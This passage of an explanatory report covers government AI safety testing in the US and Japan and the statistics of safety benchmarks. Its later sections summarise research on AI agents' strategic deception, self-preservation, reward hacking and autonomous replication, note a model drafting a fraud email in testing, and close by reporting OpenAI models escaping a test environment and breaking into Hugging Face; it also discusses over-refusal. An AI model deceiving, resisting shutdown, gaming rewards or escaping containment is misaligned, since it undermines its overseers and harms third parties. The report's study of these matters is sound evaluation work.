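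Marks, a risk consultant, approves of the decision not to give every organisation the same list of tests, citing the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. He still expects pressure to turn the framework into a checklist. He doesn't dwell on the drawbacks of its flexibility. A company that sets its own objectives can choose ones that its product already meets, and buyers will struggle to compare products whose makers set different objectives.

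### Testing before release

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before public release. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because refusals would otherwise hide what a model can do.

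The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI chairs the TRAINS task force, through which specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War can take part in evaluations. Under its partnerships, CAISI can share results confidentially with developers, while under the Action Plan it is expected to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The public therefore learns more about Chinese models, through CAISI's detailed reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai, than about the unreleased American models CAISI tests.

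Even results on Chinese models have not always come out promptly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. In July 2026, the American and British institutes took only days to publish their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 got an average of 17 steps into a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July. Prompt results matter for open-weight models because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

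In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) confirms that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

### Who directs the centre

The centre has a small budget and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST then became acting director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic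 congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI could not be without a leader while Chinese models were advancing.

The White House has meanwhile taken a closer interest in the centre. In October, Reuters cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, under the White House arrangement, the centre's staff reported informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, though a more prominent centre might also have less freedom to publish unwelcome results.

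ABC News also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. NIST has continued to issue guidance on how to test models, including its draft on uplift studies, but outside researchers also need the test results to find mistakes in the method.

In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has also sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that six developers are involved, and that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety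 and security standards. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

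## What Japan's AI Safety Institute does

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) mainly helps companies test their own systems. It writes guides, publishes a free testing tool, and brings companies and researchers together to build benchmarks. In March 2026, six months after CAISI published its security tests of DeepSeek's models, J-AISI was still planning to build an environment for third-party testing, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

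J-AISI is a small secretariat that coordinates 12 ministries and agencies, from health to defence, and five related organisations. Four of the five organisations do research: NICT in communications, NII in informatics, AIST in industrial science and RIKEN across the natural sciences. The fifth, the IPA, promotes information technology and houses the secretariat. *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), an overview from July, describes two bodies above the secretariat: a council led by the Cabinet Office, which reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee, which reviews J-AISI's own projects. Akiko Murakami, who heads J-AISI and chairs the steering committee, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

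J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. By its count, CAISI had about 60 and the British institute about 200. In December 2025, the Japanese cabinet adopted a plan to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately, which would bring it level with CAISI. Hiring is difficult because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what J-AISI can offer them. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members handle information under different rules, and it admits that its layers of governance slow its responses. By July it had gone from six teams to three, including one for evaluation and research.

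### From six principles to a test

J-AISI defines AI safety broadly, as a human-centred state in which safety and fairness reduce the risks that AI use brings to society, and in which privacy, security and transparency are also present. These risks can be physical, psychological or economic. If the woman with the abscess took a chatbot's advice, her infection might spread, she might become frightened, and she might waste money on a drug that can't drain an abscess. J-AISI's definition would cover all three harms, though none is among the dangers that CAISI's mandate singles out.

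Companies can't test a chatbot against a definition this general, so J-AISI breaks it down in version 1.10 of its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (March 2025). The guide starts with the principles in the government's AI Guidelines for Business and keeps six of them as "key elements". One of the six is "safety" in the narrower sense of avoiding harm to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment. J-AISI then drew ten evaluation perspectives from Japanese, American, British and Singaporean documents and linked each to one or more of the elements. The last column of the table applies the perspectives to the medicines chatbot.

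| Perspective | Key elements | A question for the medicines chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Human-centric, safety, fairness | Does it refuse to explain how to poison someone? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Human-centric, safety, transparency | Are the doses it gives correct? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Human-centric, fairness, transparency | Can all users understand its advice? |
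| High-risk and unintended use | Human-centric, safety | What does it tell someone who is avoiding a dentist? |
| Privacy | Privacy protection | Can one user extract another's medical details? |
| Security | Ensuring security | Can an attacker get round its rules? |
| Explainability | Transparency | Does it show where its advice comes from? |
| Robustness | Safety, transparency | Does its answer change if someone rewords the question? |
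| Data quality | Safety, fairness, transparency | Is the medical information it uses accurate? |
| Verifiability | Transparency | Do its records let someone check what it did? |

Suppose a company built the chatbot to explain prescriptions that its users already have. The woman has no prescription, so hers is an unintended use. J-AISI starts from the principle that AI should not damage people's lives or bodies. Its aim is therefore that providers should try to prevent unintended use and also make sure that it causes no serious harm when it happens anyway. For the matching test item, a tester enters data for an unintended use and checks whether the system can avoid output that may harm the user's life, body or property, or can reject the output. The company could write 100 messages like the woman's and count the failures.

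First, though, the company would have to decide which replies "may harm" her. The item does not specify whether a reply that names the antibiotic and sends her to hospital should pass. A bare refusal passes, because the item allows rejection. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, J-AISI provides the background concept and a sketch of the instrument, and leaves the systematised concept to the company. That is reasonable in a guide for banks as well as hospitals, but two companies could report passing this item after testing for different things.

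Some of the items require a study of users. For example, a tester can't learn from grading replies alone whether people can tell the system's output from information that comes from a human, or whether the system leads them into choices that disadvantage them. But the methods J-AISI describes are automated tools, red teaming, benchmarks and checklists, and reviews of a company's policies and documents, so a company that used only these would have to guess what its users believe.

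J-AISI expects the managers who develop or provide a system to do most of the evaluation. It recommends that experts from outside the project also take part, and hopes that third-party evaluation will develop as auditing did in accounting. Outsiders matter more than they would under a stricter guide, because this guide lets companies define failure for themselves, and they have an interest in finding few failures.

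Version 1.10 mainly covers a system's direct effects on its users. J-AISI widened the scope in July 2026. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), its Japanese summary of version 1.20, attributes the change to the spread of AI agents. J-AISI staff took more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents and added two perspectives under the heading "observation and control". One covers what an agent does on its own, and the other covers how it interacts with outside systems. The guide now includes direct damage to networks, databases and other companies' services, so it would apply to an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. It still excludes effects on the people around a user and on society.

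A sample item for agents is whether an operator can observe and control high-risk actions such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions. Someone must define those actions in advance, so the item covers only known dangers, as do most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed. Another new item is whether the system adjusts its output to the user's state. The results of *Safe for Whom?* support including it.

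### The red-teaming guide and the free tool

J-AISI published a second guide, on red teaming, to help companies prepare for malicious users. Testers develop detailed attack scenarios and then try them on the system in its real environment. After trying the method on a prototype, J-AISI revised the guide in March 2025 to add detailed procedures and reports. Written procedures make it easier for another team to repeat a test, but they are less help in finding attacks that nobody has described yet.

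Companies had trouble turning the two guides into test items and datasets because the work took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. In September 2025, J-AISI therefore released an open-source tool that includes a dataset. A company can use the tool as it is or adapt it. The maker of the medicines chatbot would probably want to add questions about antibiotics, but its score would then no longer be comparable with another company's.

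The following month, about ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft, joined a task force to try the tool and suggest improvements. According to the *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026), they found too few ready-made datasets for particular uses. They wanted tests of multi-turn conversations, more sophisticated attacks, agents, and systems that handle images. They also asked for test items that reflect Japanese conditions, such as public morals and age-related risks, and for several grading models whose verdicts could be combined to reduce the bias of any one model.

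The request for longer conversations is easy to justify because a tool that sends single prompts would miss most of the unsafe conversations in TAF-MED.

The companies' main complaint, that they have no clear thresholds, is harder to deal with. A company that finds a 5% failure rate can't tell whether that is good enough, and the task force warned that this uncertainty may delay the adoption of AI. Its members want minimum standards for every system and recommended ones for particular risks, though they accept that thresholds would be difficult to validate. A clear threshold also requires a clear definition of failure. With a 5% limit, the medicines chatbot might pass under the outcome definition of harmful advice but fail under the supply definition.

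The task force also wants test results to help companies show that they took reasonable care. Three of the four experts it interviewed work wholly or partly on law. A legal benefit would give companies a reason to test, but also a reason to stop once they had enough evidence to defend themselves. All the members that J-AISI names are companies, so the list of gaps shows what developers find difficult and may omit problems that patients would have raised.

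### Twelve effects on society

In its status report, J-AISI acknowledges that it needs to work with others on "areas that cannot be solved by technology alone". It had already begun to survey such areas in its *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025), which was researched by the security firm NRI SecureTechnologies. Unlike the testing guides, this study covers how AI affects people other than the user, as well as institutions and industries.

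The researchers searched for publicly available material with keywords such as "disinformation" and "work environment", and collected about 50 sources. Roughly 70% were news reports, because the researchers wanted cases that were having a large effect at the time. They picked the 20 they judged most serious, most likely and most specific to AI, and regrouped them into 12 topics. These include overreliance on AI, biased output, cyberattacks, intellectual property, jobs, inequality, misinformation and the environment. They also interviewed ten organisations, two for each of five topics.

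This design can show what kinds of harm people report, who is affected and how the harm might happen. In the chapter on overreliance, J-AISI describes three cases in which someone talked to a chatbot at length and then attempted a killing or died by suicide. It also cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in Japan by the advertising company Dentsu, in which about 65% said they could share their feelings with AI and 41.9% of teenagers said they talked to it at least once a week. The chapter also reports a benefit, citing a meta-analysis which found that students who used AI as a tutor improved at higher-order thinking.

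J-AISI concludes that the three cases reflect structural risks in chatbot design and in users' psychological state, and were not accidents. That may be right, but three cases can't establish it without a comparison group. The survey measures how close people feel to AI, which is different from harm.

Relying on the news also favours dramatic cases when choosing topics for the list, as it does in incident monitoring. Keyword searches mostly find problems that already have a name. Because most of their material was news reports, the researchers had little basis for judging how likely each effect was, although likelihood was one of their three criteria. The 12 topics are therefore not a ranking, and a harm's absence from the list is no evidence that it is rare.

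The interviews add detail about Japan but can't show how common anything is. If half the organisations in an industry had some problem, two chosen at random would both be free of it a quarter of the time. The researchers also didn't choose organisations at random, since they favoured topics where they could find organisations directly affected. J-AISI notes that the answers reflect each organisation's views and that the list of topics may be incomplete.

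J-AISI also matched the topics to its six key elements, and not all of them fit well. It places jobs and AI's effect on the environment only under "human-centric", although its own guide defines "safety" to include avoiding damage to the environment. An element that covers both unemployment and carbon emissions gives a tester little idea of what to measure.

J-AISI presents the study as groundwork for impact-based evaluations, and a list of topics is enough for that. The next step would be to choose one topic and measure it. For overreliance, researchers could run a randomised trial of a companion chatbot and compare how often participants in each group see friends or seek help when unwell.

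### A benchmark built by volunteers

Companies that lack datasets may eventually get them from another project. Satoshi Sekine, a language researcher at NII and a deputy head of J-AISI, leads this effort to build safety benchmarks "with All Japan/One Team". In slides inviting people to join, *「生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト」ご紹介とお誘い*, Sekine (2025) argues that developers can't impose a definition of safety and that users decide in the end. Because developers still need something concrete to work with, he proposes that they draft benchmarks and criteria and present them to the public.

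The project has eight divisions. One covers general safety, including bias, information leaks and misuse. The others cover specialised fields such as healthcare and law, jailbreaks, security, agents, systems that handle several kinds of data, robots, and the platform that will run the tests. Participants are unpaid, and 74 had joined by late October 2025. J-AISI administers the project and was due to take over its funding in April 2026. The schedule allowed a year from that month to build the full benchmarks and left open what would happen after March 2027. That is a risk because a benchmark needs new questions as models learn the old ones.

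The result may resemble AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 sensitive questions with safe reference answers that Sekine's group at NII published in September 2024. People wrote every item by hand, and some cover topics that are especially sensitive in Japan and that a translated American benchmark would probably miss, such as discrimination over someone's place of origin and phone fraud by callers posing as relatives. The answers prioritize avoiding harm over being useful. The group also planned a set of questions that resemble the dangerous ones but deserve an answer, to identify models that refuse too much.

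AnswerCarefully reserves 336 of its questions for evaluation, six for each of 56 narrow types of harm. That is enough to estimate a model's overall failure rate, but too few to estimate its rate for each type reliably. At 95% confidence, a model that passed all six questions on one type could still fail up to 39% of such questions. A company that wanted to know whether its chatbot is safe on one subject would need many more questions on that subject.

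Sekine says users must decide, but it is not clear how they will. The plan gave the public one early chance to react, at an open event in spring 2026 where the divisions were to present samples and criteria. The evaluation data will stay secret inside the testing platform, which protects the scores but means users will have to judge the benchmark mainly from its criteria and a few examples. A panel of users could read the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement, much as outside experts review exam papers before students sit them.

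### Questions that keep changing

Evaluators can guard against models that have learned the test questions by keeping the questions secret or, as NICT is trying to do, by continually writing new ones. On 14 October 2026, NICT announced a joint effort with the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet to put its "active evaluation platform" into use. According to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す* (2026), the three organisations argue that a developer can train a model on a fixed question set and get a high score without making the model safer, and that fixed questions also miss new kinds of misuse.

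The platform automatically generates risky prompts, sends them to a model and grades the replies. Two parts exist as prototypes. WISDOM-AR detects replies that are abusive or would help someone commit a crime. In one example, a test prompt requested an email in the name of an invented official body, and an openly available model wrote one that could have been used for investment fraud. WISDOM-CE compares replies with a large collection of web pages to find errors. It found that a foreign model had contradicted the well-known plot of the folk tale *Momotaro*, in which a dog accompanies the hero to an island of ogres.

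A folk tale is an easy case because the version most people know is the correct one, but in medicine the common belief may be wrong. If many web pages recommended antibiotics for any toothache, a chatbot that correctly advised against this would contradict them. NICT plans to keep improving its grading methods, and for health questions it would need to give more weight to how reliable the pages are than to how many agree.

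New prompts also make results harder to compare. Suppose a model fails on 5% of the prompts in June and 8% in July. It may have got worse, or the July prompts may have been harder. Testers can find out by running the June version of the model on the July prompts, or by including the same few secret prompts every month. To compare two models, they can give both the same new batch.

The platform also generates training data to correct the problems it finds. This is useful to developers, but it could bring back the weakness that the three organisations set out to remove. A model trained on this data will probably do better on the platform's next prompts, which come from the same generator, but it might not do better against a person who phrases things differently. Red-teamers without access to the platform could test whether it does.

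Preferred Networks has another interest in the results, because it may end up helping to test its own models. It will build its next model into the platform, and Sakura, which hosts Preferred Networks' models, is considering using the platform to test the models it hosts. 日本時事新聞 notes that the announcement didn't say which models the platform will test, how often, or how much of the results will be published. Full publication would let outsiders see whether Japanese models get easier treatment than foreign ones.

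There seems to be demand for such a service, as NICT reports that many Japanese companies it consulted value third-party evaluation. Sakura hopes to begin running the platform in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027, and the communications ministry has requested about 46 billion yen for that year to develop and build it. The finance ministry had not yet decided on the request when the article appeared in November.

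### The shortage of expertise

Outside critics doubt that the Japanese government has enough people who understand AI. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that only the communications and economy ministries have any expertise in AI, and that even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office relies on short-term transfers, mostly from those two ministries. Because civil servants usually stay for life, few people with technical backgrounds join from outside.

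The criticism concerns the government as a whole and dates from before the plan to double J-AISI's staff. It still matters for testing because the Cabinet Office leads the council above J-AISI. If J-AISI filled its new posts with people on short transfers, many would leave soon after learning to run a test. The five related organisations partly address this problem, since NICT and NII already employ specialists who build tests and models.

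CSIS also points out that voluntary guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies. A small firm can build a medicines chatbot on another company's model without hearing of J-AISI's guides. The free tool would save it money, but its staff would still have to choose the test items and interpret the results. The task force included large companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, which are better able to do both.

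According to CSIS, Japan has so far worried more about AI's present social effects than about future systems that might threaten humanity, and J-AISI's broad definition of safety fits that pattern. More capable models are now changing the government's priorities. In June 2026, six months after adopting its AI plan, the government drafted a revision because of the growing risk of cyberattacks that use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft calls for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers. J-AISI had already signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and it intends to use its planned testing environment to evaluate the misuse of leading models. That will take time or help from abroad, since even the British institute, which had more than six times J-AISI's staff in March,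 needed months and outside help to build Zero Energy.

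## Does a safety score measure one thing?

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages each model's results on five benchmarks into a single score. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would find such scores convenient to compare. People commonly read the score as a measure of how safe the model is.

Suppose two medicines chatbots each score 80 out of 100 on the average of two tests. In 35% of conversations, the first supplies drugs to someone who is avoiding a doctor, and in 5% it wrongly tells someone that an infection will clear up by itself. The second has these failure rates reversed. The equal scores don't show that the woman with the abscess faces a different danger from each chatbot.

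A single attribute, such as caution, might produce the results on both tests, and the score would then measure that attribute. Otherwise, the score is what Borsboom calls an index, and its publisher should be able to defend the choice of components and their weights. Critics of safety scores argue that many are not justified in either way. Defenders reply that a rough ranking can still be useful.

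### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, is a method for checking whether one attribute could have produced a set of results. It starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, or *item*. In AI testing, the test-takers are models, the items are usually prompts, and each cell records whether the model passed.

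A computer program then estimates an *ability* for each model and two numbers for each item. An item's *difficulty* is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its *discrimination* is how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. In a safety test, ability means a tendency to respond safely, and a difficult prompt is one that trips up even fairly cautious models. Together these numbers give the chance p of passing:

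p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and e is about 2.718. When a is 1 for every item, this formula is equivalent to the simple one from AI 800-3.

Suppose two chatbots with abilities of 1 and −1 answer a prompt of difficulty 0. If the prompt's discrimination is 1, they pass it 73% and 27% of the time. If it is 3, they pass it 95% and 5% of the time, so the prompt separates them much better. A prompt that every model passes doesn't distinguish between them, so researchers usually discard it. The scale has no natural unit, so programs commonly set the average ability near 0 and the spread near 1. An ability therefore shows where a model stands among those tested, not how safe it is in absolute terms.

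Some versions add a *floor* to allow for lucky passes, because even a model with no relevant ability will get about a fifth of five-option multiple-choice questions right.

The formula has a strong implication. As long as every discrimination is positive, a model with more ability has a better chance on every item. But suppose one chatbot is better at declining blunt requests for antibiotics, while another is better when the request is buried in a long story about a sick aunt. No single ability can put each of them ahead on one kind of prompt. Researchers can then give each model several abilities:

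log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …

If the abilities correlate closely across models, reporting them as one number loses little information. Assuming more abilities makes it easier to fit a given set of results, whether or not the extra abilities correspond to anything real. Researchers therefore fit versions with different numbers of abilities to some of the results and compare how well they predict the rest.

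### What HarmBench measures

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Indiana University and Google, applied this method to HELM Safety to find out whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests underlies the scores. Four of the five benchmarks might plausibly measure this tendency, but three of them are nearly saturated, with models passing between 92% and 94% of items on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%, so it provides most of what the leaderboard can still show about refusals.

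The auditors had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had graded every reply on a five-point scale, and the auditors counted a pass only when both gave full marks. They held out a fifth of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

They judged the predictions by *log-loss*, which penalises a version for giving a low probability to what happened. A lower score is better, and giving every outcome a 50% chance yields 0.693. The table's last column converts each log-loss into the typical probability the version gave to the true result.

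| Version of the formula | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, with difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with difficulty only | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with difficulty, discrimination and a floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three named abilities | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven named abilities | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case against a single ability. A version with discriminations is equivalent to one without them when they are all equal, so it should fit the known results at least as well. Here it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed to find the best fit. The auditors rightly base their main comparison on the best version with one ability, at 0.322. The version with three abilities still did better in all five splits.

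The three abilities correspond to three kinds of request in HarmBench: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 that come with a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Dividing the items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and harassment, predicts the hidden results about equally well. The audit is therefore evidence that HarmBench measures more than one ability, but it doesn't establish how many.

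Copyright accounts for much of the problem. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, but only at 0.451 with ability on copyright. According to the auditors, whether a model can reproduce a song or a book depends mostly on what it memorised in training, whereas declining to explain how to make a poison depends on recognising the request as harmful. An average of the two scores therefore reflects both how much a model memorised and how cautious it is.

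When the auditors removed the copyright items, a statistical model with two abilities still predicted better than one with a single ability, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. That means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from 75% to 76%. Part of even this small gap may be an artefact, because the single-ability model was of the kind that had fitted the full set so badly. A single refusal score would be much easier to justify on a leaderboard that reported copyright separately.

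### Comparing equally able models

If a single tendency to refuse produces the results, two models that have it to the same degree should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Psychologists call violations of this rule *differential item functioning*, and check for them to find exam questions that favour one group of candidates over others of equal ability.

The auditors compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and, within each band, compared how often each company's models passed each item. With so many items, some gaps will look large by chance, so the auditors simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference. They flagged an item only if, in 95% of those sets, its gap was larger than the biggest simulated gap. They flagged 13 items this way and 17 with a second statistical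 method.

They then matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, which reduced the 13 flags to one and the 17 to two. A total that mixes different kinds of request can produce this pattern. If one company's models were better at withholding copyrighted text and the other's were better at refusing direct requests, two models with equal totals would differ on both kinds of item. Matching them on copyright alone would remove the gap on the copyright items.

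But finer matching can also hide a real difference between companies, because the auditors estimated each ability from the same items they were checking. When they matched by topic, the first method still flagged two cybercrime items, and the second flagged four.

The number of flagged items doesn't show which group is safer on average. Models available only through a company's service passed 78% of items and open-weight models passed 51%, yet neither method flagged any items when comparing the two groups. The gap in their averages was consistent with a difference in ability that affected all the items in the same way.

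All these results come from 81 models, many of them closely related. GPT-5 appears in three sizes, and Claude Opus 4 appears both with and without extended reasoning. Related models share training methods and tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less evidence than 81 unrelated models would. Quirks shared by a company's models may also inflate the developer flags. The newest models, including GPT-5.1, are about a year old.

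The hidden results also came from models whose other results the program had been given. The audit shows that three abilities help predict how such a model will respond to another HarmBench prompt, but it didn't test predictions for models whose results the program had never been given.

### Eight benchmarks and an opposing pull

HarmBench is one benchmark, but a safety score usually combines several. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for a smaller set of factors that would explain how those abilities vary together. For the 134 models with complete grades, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three together explained 77%.

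The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so knowing that a model refuses dangerous requests barely helps predict whether it repeats common falsehoods.

One of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless questions that look dangerous. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, another test of refusals, tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of these benchmarks therefore combines scores that tend to move in opposite directions.

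The score also counts refusals several times. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is purely a test of over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every message would be useless, but it would score 100% on the five and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across those six.

The names of the three factors may be misleading, because the benchmarks in each group are also graded in the same way. Both contextual-harm benchmarks search replies for set phrases, both truthfulness benchmarks use specialised scoring programs, and all four refusal benchmarks, including OR-Bench-Hard, use language models as graders. The truthfulness group also pairs a test of common falsehoods with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, though the two seem to test different things. The three factors may therefore partly reflect the type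 of grader used rather than three separate attributes.

Regrading the same replies with one method would show how much of the pattern depends on the grading. The conflict between refusing and answering would probably remain, since it appears among benchmarks that already use similar graders. The number of factors is less certain, because one statistical check supported three and another supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that they can't clearly decide between the two from their data.

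### When graders disagree

A grader's habits can affect a score even if every item tests the same attribute. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 to see how researchers check their graders when they evaluate AI agents. Of these papers, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

The correction matters most when nearly all the grades are the same. Suppose two graders, without reading the replies, each mark a random 95% of them safe and the rest unsafe. They will agree on 90.5% of the replies. Five of the papers reported only this kind of raw percentage. Another 11 used a statistic that didn't suit their design, such as one that treats grades of 1 and 5 as no further apart than grades of 4 and 5. Two chose a suitable statistic but didn't explain how to interpret the result, and the remaining 11 did everything Caban asks.

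By this count, 80% of the papers fell short, but that figure is less certain than the 26. Caban coded the papers himself and had three language models do the same. The four coders agreed well on which statistic each paper reported, but their agreement on whether it was the right one was below the minimum that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. Their estimates of the share that fell short ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban also picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so failures are probably overrepresented in the sample.

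Some of the 26 had only one grader, so agreement between graders could not be measured. Several well-known agent benchmarks grade with a fixed rule, such as checking whether a database ends up in the right state. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same answer, but that result can be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital" as a correct answer about France. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. For such tests, the useful check is to compare the rule's results with human judgments.

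A study that Caban cites compared automated grades with human ones. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835, while a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human grades at 0.567. A panel of three models scored lower, at 0.432, so adding graders evidently doesn't guarantee a better verdict. A rule that searched for matching text reached 0.049, which is close to chance.

Human graders can be unreliable too. Caban mentions a study in which three psychiatrists graded chatbot replies about mental health and agreed less often than they would have by chance. He argues that such a result shows nobody has defined the concept well enough to grade it, and that lowering the standard would be the wrong response. Averaging the psychiatrists' grades would produce one number, but it would be hard to name the attribute it measured.

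### A common factor that may only be size

Scores can also rise together because they have a common cause that nobody was trying to measure. Larger language models do better at most tasks, so a statistical analysis may find a "general ability" that mostly reflects their size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis published in February 2026, Ryan Kearns tried to separate ability from size.

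Kearns used scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. He ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores alone and found one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, tended to score higher on this factor, and he concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size.

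His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, treats size as something that influences a model's abilities, which in turn influence its scores:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = weighted sum of the abilities + error specific to the task

The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The error term accounts for quirks of a task, such as confusing instructions, so they don't count as ability. Kearns also converted the scores with a version of the item-response formula that allows for guessing. In his model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and none dominated.

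Kearns takes this as confirmation that the dominant factor was an artifact of size, but he had both converted the scores and included size. When he converted the scores and left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same split. The conversion seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size added little. Size may still explain the dominant factor, but this comparison doesn't confirm it.

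He also tested how well his method predicts scores by hiding one task at a time and estimating the best models' scores on it from their other results. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The advantage over the rival was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods did much better than size alone, so the scores contain information about more than model size.

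None of the 19 tasks concerns safety. General capability might be the unwanted common cause behind a refusal score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that many widely used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Kearns's approach could help if researchers entered each model's general capability as an upstream cause and checked whether the safety scores still had anything in common.

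### Eight properties without a total

Some safety questions involve several attributes that should not be averaged into one score. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence that AI agents might escape their developers' control. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties taken from published accounts of how this could happen. The properties include strategic deception, self-preservation and an agent's ability to make working copies of itself.

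Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If any of the three ratings was "insufficient", they called the evidence speculative. Otherwise they labelled the property weakly or highly plausible, or weakly or highly implausible, depending on the direction and quality of the evidence. The labels are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean the danger is unlikely.

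| Judgement | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

*Goal misgeneralisation* means pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere, and *reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how the system is rewarded. No study got the top rating for whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The evidence on replication was speculative because it came from only two studies, which had opposite results.

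Several of these labels depend on how strict the raters were. Uuk and colleagues worked out that a harsher rater would have downgraded five of the six "weakly plausible" properties to speculative. Only strategic deception, with seven assessments, would have kept its label. A more generous rater would have reversed the verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. The three raters had also seen the same AI-written notes on possible flaws, so their votes were not fully independent.

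The conclusion about situational awareness is a poor guide to current models in any case, because the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025. That was well before OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

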